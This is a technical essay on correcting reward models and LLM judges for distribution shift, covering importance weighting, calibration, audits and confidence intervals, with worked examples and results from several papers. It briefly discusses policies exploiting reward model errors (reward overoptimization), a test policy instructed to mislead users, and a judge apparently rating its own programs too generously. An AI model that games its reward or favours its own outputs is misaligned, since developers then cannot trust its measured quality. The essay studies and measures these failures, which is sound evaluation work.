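Importance weighting changes how much each labelled comparison counts in training, whereas feature matching, as in DIAL, changes how the reward model represents responses. If a policy used to write short answers and now writes long ones, the few old comparisons between long answers get large weights and the many between short answers get small ones. The reward model then trains on the old human choices, but with roughly the mix of short and long answers that the new policy would produce. Neither importance weighting nor feature matching needs new labels, and both can change how the reward model ranks responses.

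### The weight for a pair of responses

Let z be one labelled comparison, made up of a prompt, two responses and a human choice. Write p_S(z) and p_T(z) for its probability under the source and target distributions, and ℓ(z) for the reward model's loss on it. The average loss on the target is

Σ p_T(z) ℓ(z) = Σ p_S(z) · [p_T(z)/p_S(z)] · ℓ(z).

The right-hand side averages the loss over source data, multiplying each example's loss by the importance weight w = p_T(z)/p_S(z). A developer can estimate this average from the old comparisons alone.

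Ackermann and colleagues work out this weight for a policy that changes during training. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it is

w = [P(x) π_new(y⁺|x) π_new(y⁻|x) P(y⁺ beats y⁻|x)] / [P(x) π_old(y⁺|x) π_old(y⁻|x) P(y⁺ beats y⁻|x)].

The prompt's probability and the human preference appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel:

w = [π_new(y⁺|x)/π_old(y⁺|x)] · [π_new(y⁻|x)/π_old(y⁻|x)].

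If the new policy is three times as likely as the old policy to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a developer who still has the old policy can compute both ratios exactly. Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier method, weights each response by its probability under the new policy without dividing by its probability under the old one. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects the shift only if the old policy gave all responses the same probability.

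The derivation requires two assumptions. People must judge the same pair the same way as before, or the preference terms don't cancel. The source data must also cover the target, because a response that the old policy could never write has no finite weight. Language models formally satisfy the second assumption, since they give every text a positive probability, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never appear in a real dataset.

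If the prompts change too, the developer has to multiply the weight by P_T(x)/P_S(x). The developer has to estimate this ratio because no language model provides it.

### Why some reward models need no weights

A reward model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probability of each human choice for every pair. That setting minimizes the expected loss on every pair, so it also minimizes any weighted average of those losses. With unlimited data that cover the target distribution, the model therefore learns the same scores with or without weights. When data are limited, the weights mostly add noise.

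A misspecified reward model can't fit every pair, so training has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can represent only a straight-line effect of length. If most source answers are under 300 words, the best line slopes up. The best line slopes down for a new policy that writes 300 to 600 words, but the old reward model still gives longer answers higher scores. Giving enough weight to source comparisons between answers over 300 words reverses the slope. If the source data contain no such answers, no choice of weights can reverse it.

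Ackermann and colleagues take the weighting method from Shimodaira's 2000 work on covariate shift. They interpret overoptimization as covariate shift combined with misspecification, so they do not expect more data of the original kind to fix it.

A larger network would fix the example with length, but the Bradley-Terry formula can also be misspecified, because it reduces each response to a single number. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, and the scores that fit best depend on how often each response appears in the training pairs.

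| Responses in the training pairs | Best scores for A, B, C | Predicted share preferring A to B | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | −0.48, 0.48, 0 | 28% | 67% |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.48, 0, −0.48 | 62% | 67% |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0, −0.48, 0.48 | 62% | 67% |

When most responses are C, training mainly compares A and B with C. B usually beats C and A usually loses to it, so B gets the higher score, although most people prefer A to B. A developer whose data has equal shares of all three can get the scores in the second row by giving pairs of C with A or B a weight of 0.72 and pairs of A with B a weight of 0.09.

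Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this dependence is general. With unlimited data from a policy π, the best Bradley-Terry reward model predicts the correct average win rate for each response against π's responses, but it can still be wrong about individual pairs. If it is wrong about any pair, the best scores are different for some other policy that produces the same set of responses in different proportions.

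Weighting can therefore fit the reward model to the current policy without leading to a good final policy. In the example, when the policy mostly writes C, the reweighted model scores B highest. Once the policy mostly writes B, the model scores A highest, and once the policy mostly writes A, the model scores C highest. Repeated retraining would move the policy from C to B to A and back to C. Ackermann and colleagues likewise say that their correction removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

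Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model instead, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. It can learn that 67 percent prefer A to B, 67 percent prefer B to C and 67 percent prefer C to A, so in the ideal case its predictions don't depend on how often each response appears. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy produces each response a third of the time. But they acknowledge that a preference model with limited data or capacity may still depend on the policy that generated the data, because it is more accurate where it has more examples. Importance weighting could also help such a model.

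### The cost of large weights

Weighted training follows the comparisons with the largest weights, so its result can depend on a handful of human choices. Ackermann and colleagues bound the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's expected loss on the target exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √((2/N) · log(2/δ)).

W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on a pair, and N is the number of pairs. R_N measures how easily a reward model of this kind can fit random labels on N pairs. Both terms shrink as N grows, so the weighted model approaches the best fit for the target. Unweighted training generally doesn't approach that fit if the model is misspecified.

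If scores stay between −2 and 2, the loss on a pair is at most 4.02. With 278,496 pairs, as in the experiments below, and 95 percent confidence, the second term is about 0.02W. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing useful once W reaches about 34. W reaches that level if the new policy is six times as likely as the old one to write each of the two responses in a pair.

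A typical case isn't much better than the worst case that the bound assumes. The usual measure of how much data is effectively left after weighting is the effective sample size, N divided by the average squared weight. If the logarithm of each response's probability ratio is normally distributed, the average squared weight for pairs is e^(4K) at a KL divergence of K from the old policy. A divergence of 1 leaves the equivalent of about 5,100 of the 278,496 pairs, a divergence of 2 leaves 93, and a divergence of 3 leaves fewer than two. Plots of the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues extend to a divergence of about 80.

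The average squared weight also limits how wrong an unweighted reward model can be about a new policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds this error by multiplying the training error by the square root of the average squared weight, calculated for single responses. If the root mean squared error on the source data is 0.1 and the average squared weight is 25, the error in the policy's average reward is at most 0.5. The paper splits the multiplier into one factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. If these factors are 2 and 5, the multiplier is at most 10.

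### Retraining during reinforcement learning

Ideally, a developer would recompute the weights and retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would take too long. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (Ackermann et al.) does both after every 100,000 training samples. It first trains an ordinary reward model and runs PPO against it. It then weights the original comparisons for the current policy, trains a new reward model on them, and continues PPO with the new rewards.

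PPO normally penalises distance from the starting policy, because the reward model is most accurate there. After each switch to a retrained reward model, the method instead penalises distance from the policy at the time of the switch. It also resets the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the expected reward, because both were adapted to the old reward model. For Pythia 1B, a small language model, retraining the reward model twice raised the total training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

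The team tested the method on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with reference summaries, and on short chat requests. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the gold labels for both the training comparisons and the final evaluation. The table shows how often this model scored the policy's response higher than the reference response. Only the first row averages three random seeds. On TL;DR, the policy with one weighted retraining was trained on 200,000 samples, and the other two policies were trained on 300,000.

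| Policy and task | Ordinary training | One weighted retraining | Two weighted retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, TL;DR | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Ordinary training means PPO, except for Pythia 6.9B, where it means GRPO. The gains on TL;DR are large compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for Pythia 1B), and the gains on chat are smaller. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B may partly reflect a poor PPO run, since PPO did much worse with this model than with the smaller Pythia 1B.

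### Did the weights cause the gain?

To reduce the noise in these experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into e^0.1, or about 1.11. They also replaced the old policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90 percent old and 10 percent new. This limits every ratio to 10 before the power is applied, and therefore every weight to 1.002. Even a ratio of e^−100 becomes a weight of 0.90, so the corrected reward model trained on nearly the same loss as the original.

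The team tested the other changes separately, with one random seed for Pythia 1B on TL;DR.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, one weighted retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two weighted retrainings | 71.7% |

Changing only the reference policy for the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the best result. This run kept the original reward model throughout. The full method did better by 1.1 points with one retraining and by 4.2 with two, and with a single seed the smaller difference could easily be chance. (ProRL, a method that another team developed at the same time, uses the change of reference on its own.)

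Even the remaining gain may not come from the weights. Two reward models trained on almost the same loss can differ by chance, for example because they saw the data in a different order. If the policy has learned to exploit errors that only the first model makes, switching to the second removes the reward for exploiting them. Retraining with equal weights would test this explanation, but no such run was reported.

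The closest evidence comes from runs that varied the power, again with one seed per setting and one weighted retraining. These runs used a slightly different version of Pythia 1B, for which PPO reached 64.4 percent, and did not include a mixture in the denominator.

| Power | Weight for a ratio of e^100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
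| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

The win rate shows no trend with the strength of the weights, though one would expect a trend if the weights were responsible for the gain. Retraining every 10,000 samples also gave clearly worse results than every 100,000, which doesn't support the theory either, because more frequent retraining should keep the reward model closer to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network is inaccurate after each reset and that frequent resets don't give it time to recover. Their measurements of its error fit this explanation.

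They also give evidence that the method does more than loosen the KL penalty. They tried PPO with penalties of different strengths, and although a weaker one helped, no setting matched the full method, even at the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty's strength alone therefore can't explain the improvement, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of moving the reference.

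The gain also appeared with different gold labels. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0 percent with PPO to 62.9 percent with one retraining and 70.4 percent with two. The method also beat PPO with smaller sets of comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest choosing the power that gives the geometric mean of the probability ratios for individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. They say that 0.001 roughly achieves this for chat responses of 106 tokens, but the exact power would be 1/106 for a single response or 1/212 for a pair, which is five to nine times as large. A power of 0.01, which is close to the exact value for one response, did exactly as well as 0.001.

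The most direct support for weighting comes from a toy problem where the team used the raw weights. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the whole surface. As the policy moved, the first reward model became worse at ranking pairs of the policy's points, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining with weights restored accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy came close to the optimum. Raw weights work here because two clouds of points on a plane can overlap heavily, while two policies that write long texts usually overlap far less.

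### Correcting for a new share of good responses

Under label shift, only the share of good responses changes, so the importance weight depends only on the label. If 50 percent of source responses and 80 percent of target responses are good, each good source response gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each bad one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with score s is good are

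P(good | s)/P(bad | s) = [P(s | good)/P(s | bad)] · [P(good)/P(bad)].

Label shift changes only the last factor, so the new log odds are

old log odds + log(target odds of good) − log(source odds of good).

If the share of good responses rises from 50 to 80 percent, the overall odds rise from 1 to 4, and the correction adds log 4, or 1.39, to every response's log odds. A response that had a 70 percent chance of being good goes from log odds of 0.85 to 2.23, which is a 90 percent chance. Because every response gets the same addition, the correction doesn't change the ranking, just as a quantile map doesn't, but it is useful for thresholds and for estimating the share of good responses.

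The target share is usually unknown. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. Roitman (2026) lists this method as Expectation Maximization for Quantification in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*. The method starts with the source share as its estimate. It then corrects each response's probability for the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

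For example, the better policy from the table in the first section gets a high score 68 percent of the time. In the source data, half of the responses were good, including 80 percent of those with a high score and 20 percent of those with a low score. The first estimate of the policy's share of good responses is therefore 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or 60.8 percent. The next estimates are 67.5 and 71.6 percent, and they eventually settle at the true share, 80 percent. The corrected chance of being good is then 94 percent for a response with a high score and 50 percent for one with a low score, which matches the table.

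The result depends on the label-shift assumption. If a high-scoring response still had an 80 percent chance of being good, the first average of 60.8 percent would be correct and every further step would make the estimate worse. If the reward model had instead started giving higher scores to responses of the same quality, the true share of good responses would still be 50 percent. As with quantile mapping, unlabelled scores alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

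### Weighted percentiles

Importance weights can also correct a percentile estimated on source data. Suppose a developer wants a margin of error around a judge's scores that covers the human rating 90 percent of the time. The simplest way is to measure the gap between score and rating on each labelled response and use the 90th percentile of the gaps as the margin. Conformal prediction adds a small adjustment for sample size, which guarantees the chosen coverage on average if the new responses come from the same distribution.

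Suppose the labelled responses are 90 percent English and 10 percent Korean, and the gap between score and rating exceeds one point for 5 percent of the English responses and 25 percent of the Korean ones. A margin of one point then covers 93 percent of the ratings. If half of the new responses are Korean, it covers only 85 percent. The importance weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each Korean response and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for each English one. Weighting the old gaps this way shows the drop in coverage without new labels, and using their weighted 90th percentile as the margin brings coverage back to 90 percent.

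*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule of this kind, taken from earlier work, for quantile regression intervals. Because the new response's true gap is unknown, the rule adds the response to the sample with an infinite gap, which widens the interval for responses with large weights. If 50 labelled responses have a total weight of 50, a new response with a weight of 6 makes up 11 percent of the combined weight, so the 90th percentile is infinite and the rule gives no useful interval. In a simulation with a known shift, the weighted intervals reached the intended coverage, while unweighted ones fell short.

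Isaev and colleagues' main result is that the coverage error of such a correction scales with √(E[w²]/m), where m is the number of labelled responses and E[w²] is the average squared weight. The effective number of labels is m/E[w²]. In the Korean example, E[w²] is 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56², or about 2.8, so 1,000 labels have an effective number of about 360. If all the new responses were Korean, E[w²] would be 10 and the effective number would be 100, which is the number of Korean responses among the 1,000.

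Isaev and colleagues prove that in an extreme case like the all-Korean one, no method that uses only the source labels can make the worst-case error shrink faster. Their bounds on the size of the error are loose, though. With 100 effective labels and a target of 90 percent, the bounds place the best achievable average error between 0.3 and 15 percentage points. A large-sample formula gives about 2.4 points for the weighted rule. They prove these limits only for cases they constructed, so other shifts may be easier.

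Coverage can also be correct overall but wrong within groups, because the groups' errors cancel. A wider margin in the example might cover 97 percent of the English ratings and 83 percent of the Korean ones, for an average of 90 percent. Setting a separate margin for each group prevents this but leaves even fewer labels for each margin. With K equally common groups in the constructed case, each group has m/(K · E[w²]) effective labels. For 1,000 labels, 25 groups and an average squared weight of 2.5, that is 16 effective labels per group.

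A developer can apply the same weights to a quantile map between judge scores and human ratings. Each cumulative share becomes a weighted share,

F_w(s) = Σ w_i · 1[s_i ≤ s] / Σ w_i,

where 1[s_i ≤ s] is 1 if score s_i is at or below s and 0 otherwise. The human ratings get the same weights. With 200 labels and the Korean example's weights, the map would be about as precise as an unweighted one fitted on 72 labels, so the maximum standard error of each share would rise from 3.5 to about 6 percentage points. The weights correct the pooled distributions for the new mix of languages, but each score still gets a single corrected value in both languages.

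Isaev and colleagues assume that the developer knows the exact weights and an upper limit on them. These conditions are hard to meet together for reward models. When the policy changes, the developer can compute the weights, but they may be extremely large. When the mix of languages or topics changes, the weights are often moderate, but the developer has to estimate them from samples of old and new prompts. None of these guarantees accounts for the error in that estimate.

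## How can quality on new data be estimated, and a failed correction detected?

A developer who has corrected a judge's scores on one policy's responses can try to estimate the average quality of a new policy's responses in two ways. The first is to reweight the old policy's logged responses towards the new policy with importance weights. The second is to generate responses from the new policy, score them with the judge, and convert the scores with a map fitted on a small labelled set.

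Causal Judge Evaluation (December 2025, revised January 2026) presents a method for comparing policies and a software package called CJE. It tests both routes and adds an audit that checks whether the map still works for the new policy.

The experiment used 4,961 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, each answered by five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and its responses served as the log. A clone used the same model and instructions with a different random seed. The other three were a larger Llama model, the base model with unusual instructions about parallel universes, and a policy instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and these ratings, rescaled to 0–1, served as the gold labels. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

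To calibrate the judge, the developers fitted an isotonic regression from its scores to GPT-5's labels on some of the base policy's responses. A second version combined the judge's score and the response's length into one prediction, then fitted the isotonic regression to the ranks of those predictions. They compared 13 estimators, running each 1,250 times. The ranking column below covers all five policies, but the error column leaves out the misleading one.

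| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| New responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| New responses, calibrated scores | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| New responses, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Logged responses, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Logged responses, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Both routes combined, with length | 94.1% | 0.026 |

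Calibration cut the direct route's error by almost three quarters but hardly changed the ranking of policies until it also used length. The ranking task was fairly easy, because four of the ten pairs include the misleading policy. If a method always gets those four right, an overall score of 94.4 percent corresponds to 91 percent on the other six pairs, and the raw judge's 90.9 percent corresponds to 85 percent.

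Reweighting the logged responses ranked the policies no better than chance, even with calibrated scores. The combined method predicts quality from new responses and uses the weighted log only to correct the prediction's errors. It did no better than the uncorrected prediction.

### Effective sample size

The stabilised weights looked good by the usual measure, effective sample size, which equals n/(1 + Var(w)) when the weights average one. The table gives it as a percentage of the full sample. Coverage is the probability that the base policy writes the kind of response the new policy typically writes.

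| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Coverage | Inflation of standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× |
| Parallel-universe instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× |
| Misleading | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× |

Stabilising fits one increasing and one decreasing function of the judge's score to the raw weights, then replaces those weights with a mixture of the two functions and a constant weight of one. It then shrinks the mixture towards one until its variance is at most one. This shrinking alone guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50 percent, so a high value after stabilising is not evidence that the log contains the right responses.

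It also suggests why the stabilised weights had a low error but couldn't rank the policies. When the weights are nearly equal, every policy's estimate is close to the base policy's average. Three of the four new policies were about as good as the base policy, so the estimates were nearly right but contained little information about how the policies differed.

The effective sample size can be misleadingly high even when the weights are unaltered. Suppose the old policy writes a poem once in 10,000 responses, the new one writes a poem 90 percent of the time, and the two are otherwise identical. A log of 1,000 responses from the old policy will probably contain no poems. If it contains none, every response has the same weight, about 0.1, or 1 after rescaling. The effective sample size is then 1,000, the maximum, even though the log has no information about 90 percent of the new policy's output.

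Another problem is that recomputing a response's probability through a commercial service did not reliably reproduce the original value. As a result, the clone's effective sample size was 26 percent. It should have been 100 percent, because the clone is the same policy as the base and all its raw weights should equal one. The developers say they can't separate the harm done by these faulty probabilities from the harm done by poor coverage.

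### A limit on what the log can show

The developers derive a lower bound on the standard error of any estimate that averages weighted labels. Let T be the set of responses that the new policy typically writes, and let α and β be the probabilities that the new and old policies, respectively, write a response in T. Suppose that repeated labels of any single response in T have a variance of at least σ².

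The weight w is fixed once the response is, so label noise adds at least w²σ² to the variance of w times the label. Within T, the weights under the old policy contribute α to the average weight, and responses in T make up a share β of the log. The average of w² over the log is therefore at least α²/β, with equality if the weights are constant within T. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

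SE ≥ σ · α/√(βn) · √(1 + χ²),

where χ² measures how much the weights vary within T.

With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and n = 5,000, the bound is 0.9/√1,000, or 0.028, times σ before multiplying by the mismatch factor. Under the same label noise, 5,000 new responses would contribute 0.014σ, so poor coverage alone only doubles the noise. Most of the inflation comes from the mismatch factor. The policy with parallel-universe instructions had the best coverage of the three altered policies but the worst inflation. Its coverage of 49.4 percent can account for a factor of at most 1/√0.494, or 1.4. If the reported inflation of 60.5 combines the two factors as the formula does, mismatch within T accounts for a factor of more than 40.

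The bound is also weaker than it looks, because σ measures only the disagreement between repeated labels of the same response. If GPT-5 always gave a response the same rating, σ would be zero and the bound would guarantee nothing. The developers didn't label any response twice, so they don't know σ. The poor rankings are stronger evidence against this route than the bound is.

Coverage falls sharply as responses get longer, even when the probabilities are exact. In a simulation with medium or large policy changes, it fell from above 80 percent at 25 tokens to below 1 percent at 400. The weighted estimate's error rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the direct estimate's error stayed near 0.01. A small KL divergence of 0.03 per token adds up to 3 over 100 tokens. If the log weights are normally distributed, the average squared weight is then e^6, or about 400, and 5,000 logged responses have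 an effective sample size of about 12. The developers advise against relying on logs when coverage is below 70 percent.

### Adding the judge's average error back

Generating new responses removes the need for weights, but the judge may still be wrong on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses a correction called prediction-powered inference for judges that call each response good or bad. It starts with the share p̂ of n responses that the judge calls good, then subtracts the judge's average error on m labelled responses:

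estimate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (judge's verdict − label).

This estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same population. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m,

where θ is the true share of good responses, p is the share the judge would call good, and d is the share on which it disagrees with the label.

Suppose 60 percent of responses are good, and the judge calls 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones good. The judge then calls 66 percent of all responses good (p) and is wrong on 18 percent (d). With 5,000 verdicts, the uncorrected share has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but it is 6 points too high, so a 95 percent confidence interval around it will almost never contain the true share. With 200 labels, the corrected estimate has no bias and a standard error of 3.0 points. Averaging the 200 labels alone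 would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

A bad judge can make the estimate noisier than using the labels alone, since the bracketed term can exceed the variance of the labels. Causal Judge Evaluation reduces this risk by calibrating the scores before adding the average residual (the label minus the calibrated score). It computes each labelled response's residual using a calibration map fitted without that response's group, so the map can't memorise the group's labels.

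In the Arena test, nominal 95 percent intervals around the raw judge averages never contained the true value. Intervals based on calibrated scores contained it between 15 and 52 percent of the time when the calibration map was treated as exact. Adding the residual correction and repeatedly resampling the prompts, refitting the map each time, raised this to 93–99 percent. With 1,000 responses and 50 labels, uncertainty about the map accounted for about 90 percent of the total variance. According to the developers' own formula for balancing the costs of labels and judge scores, about 170 labels would have been optimal.

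### Auditing the map on the new policy

Labels from the old policy can't show whether the map is still right for the new one. The audit therefore labels a random sample of the new policy's responses. If f(s) is the calibrated score and h the label, then

true average − estimated average = average of [h − f(s)],

with all averages taken over the new policy's responses. A t-test of whether the mean residual is zero is thus a direct test for bias in the estimated average.

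In the Arena test, the clone, the larger model and the policy with parallel-universe instructions passed. The misleading policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, so its calibrated average was about 0.31 too high. The developers say the ranking was still correct because this policy's corrected average is about 0.48 and the others are near 0.75. But if 0.48 were the corrected average, the uncorrected one would be 0.79, which would have ranked the misleading policy first. The 0.48 is probably the average before correction, and the true average is near 0.17.

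A smaller test on programming problems shows two ways a map can fail. In the first, a policy wrote deliberately faulty programs, and 31 percent of them scored below the 10th percentile of the base policy's scores. The map had little data in that range and levels off at the bottom, which contributed to a mean residual of −0.28. In the second, GPT-4o mini was both the policy and the judge. The mean residual was −0.065, which is consistent with the judge scoring its own programs too generously.

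The number of labels an audit needs depends on the shift δ it should detect and the standard deviation σ_r of the residuals. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detection, it is roughly

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ_r²/δ².

With an assumed σ_r of 0.3:

| True mean residual | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 1,800 |
| 0.05 | about 280 |
| 0.11 | about 60 |
| 0.31 | about 10 |

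A few dozen labels would almost certainly reveal a shift as large as the misleading policy's. About 60 would usually reveal a gap of 0.11, the size that Agnihotri and Kapoor found between their reward and the answer key on hard problems. Causal Judge Evaluation recommends 50 to 200 labels per policy. Fifty reliably detect a shift of 0.12, and 200 reliably detect one of 0.06. The default thresholds for its method's checks are meant for smaller differences, of about 0.02.

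Careful audits would substantially reduce the method's savings. At the developers' prices, labelling all 25,000 responses with GPT-5 costs $55, while scoring them with the judge and buying 250 GPT-5 labels costs $4.05. The developers base their claim of a fourteenfold saving on these figures, which exclude audits. Adding 200 audit labels for each of the four new policies raises the cost to $5.81. Using 1,800 per policy instead raises it to about $20, which is less than a threefold saving.

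Passing the test is weak evidence of low bias if the sample is small. Suppose 100 labels have a mean residual of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.03. The policy passes, but the 95 percent interval for the bias runs from −0.11 to 0.01. A developer should look at this interval instead of the pass/fail result.

When a policy fails, the developers recommend refitting the map or reporting no average for that policy. They mention adding the mean residual to the estimate but prefer not to rely on it. Adding it would leave individual scores wrong, but avoiding it seems overcautious for the average alone, since prediction-powered inference shows that the corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the map is.

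All of this requires a random sample. The CJE documentation lists random sampling as an assumption and warns that the software can't check it. Suppose users complain about 10 percent of responses, and residuals average −0.3 for those responses and zero for the rest. The true mean residual is −0.03, but an audit in which half the labeled responses drew complaints gives −0.15. If the developer knows the sampling rates, weighting the responses with complaints by 0.2 and the rest by 1.8 brings the estimate back to −0.03. CJE can also calculate how many passes and failures people should review when a judge passes nearly everything.

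### Monitoring with and without labels

A developer can compare this month's score histogram with last month's without any labels. The table compares this check with an audit on three of the invented populations from the first section, plus one in which raters have become stricter. In the source data, half the responses score high, and the map fitted to that data gives high-scoring responses an 80 percent chance of being good and low-scoring ones a 20 percent chance.

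| New population | Share scored high | Mean residual | Residual at high scores | Residual at low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same meaning | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation gone | 50% | 0 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Better policy, label shift | 68% | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Stricter raters | 50% | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The histogram changes in the first row even though the map is still correct, and it can't reveal the errors in the second and fourth rows because it contains no information about labels. Larger samples don't help. With 5,000 scores in each month, the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a difference of about 3 percentage points in cumulative shares, which will often be harmless.

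Another check that needs no labels is to score a fixed set of old responses again each month, which can reveal that the judge itself has changed, for example because its provider updated the model. Causal Judge Evaluation suggests comparing the old and new rankings of that set with Kendall's correlation. This correlation doesn't detect shifts that preserve the order, so it makes sense to compare the scores as well. The paper also suggests withholding averages when more than 5 percent of new scores fall outside the range of the labelled ones and the map is flat there.

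The audit of the mean can also miss errors, because those at high and low scores can cancel, as they do in the second row. Checking residuals separately by score band reveals these errors, and checking by language or task can reveal errors that cancel between groups.

Checking each band separately takes more labels. Detecting a residual of 0.1 in one band takes about 70 labels when σ_r is 0.3. Testing ten bands calls for a stricter significance level, which raises the number to about 120 labels per band, or 1,200 in total.

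Residuals of zero in every band don't guarantee a useful score. If the score no longer predicts the outcome, a refitted map gives every response 0.5 and still has zero residuals. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor judge their rewards by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. It is 0.16 for the original map on the source data and 0.25 for a constant prediction of 0.5.

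### When the share of good responses changes

The third row of the table is a case where the direct route fails for a known reason. It assumes that a given score keeps the same average quality, which label shift violates. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test makes the opposite assumption, that good and bad responses keep their chances of a high score:

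share good = (share scored high + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of good responses that score high, and specificity is the share of bad ones that score low. Both are 0.8 in the source data. For the better policy, the formula gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6, or 80 percent good responses, the same as the iterative method in the previous section.

Causal Judge Evaluation compared calibrated scores with the older formula on 9,999 Arena preference pairs. When the labelled and test data had the same balance of outcomes, calibrated scores had an error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the older formula at its best threshold. A separate experiment kept the test data at about 51 percent of one outcome and changed that outcome's share in the labelled data to 30 or 70 percent. The calibrated estimates were then wrong by 0.14 in the direction of the change, while the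 older formula's bias stayed below 0.007. Neither approach is safe without some labels from the new data to show which approach's assumption is closer to the truth.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The Arena results have limits. The people who built the method also tested it, on one main benchmark. All five policies answered the same prompts, so the test covers a change of policy but not of prompts. GPT-5 provided the gold labels, and the judge was another OpenAI model given the same instructions. An error shared by both models would not show up in any residual.

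In an outside reanalysis, *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined the public sample of the data, which contains 480 base-policy responses with GPT-5 labels. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61 percent of the responses, and its scores correlated with the labels at only 0.39. Without calibration, the scores predicted the labels slightly worse than always guessing the average label.

With this correlation, even unlimited judge scores would let a linear correction reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most 15 percent (the squared correlation) compared with using the labels alone. Most of the fourteenfold saving must therefore come from using far fewer labels and from applying one policy's labels to the other four, and the audit is needed to justify applying them this way. The same figures imply a residual standard deviation of about 0.21 on the base policy. At that value, an audit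 needs about 860 labels to detect a shift of 0.02.

Sood argues that the judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring them, and proposes estimating how often one policy beats another. In 49 comparisons on the same prompt, the judge gave a tie in 23 and agreed with GPT-5 in 22 of the other 26, or 85 percent. But it agreed on all 18 that involved the misleading policy and on only four of the remaining eight. Those eight are too few to say whether comparisons would help between policies of similar quality.

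The programming test uses unit tests, not a model, as the gold standard. The developers report that calibration with 97 labels reduced the error in estimated pass rates from 0.048 to 0.033, and calibration with 244 labels reduced it to 0.019. These errors cover only the two policies that passed the audit, whose pass rates were 87.2 and 87.4 percent. The base policy's pass rate was also 87.4 percent, so one could have ignored the judge and used the base policy's labelled pass rate as the estimate for all three. That rate has a standard error of about 0.034 with 97 labels and 0.021 with 244, close to the errors of the calibrated estimates.
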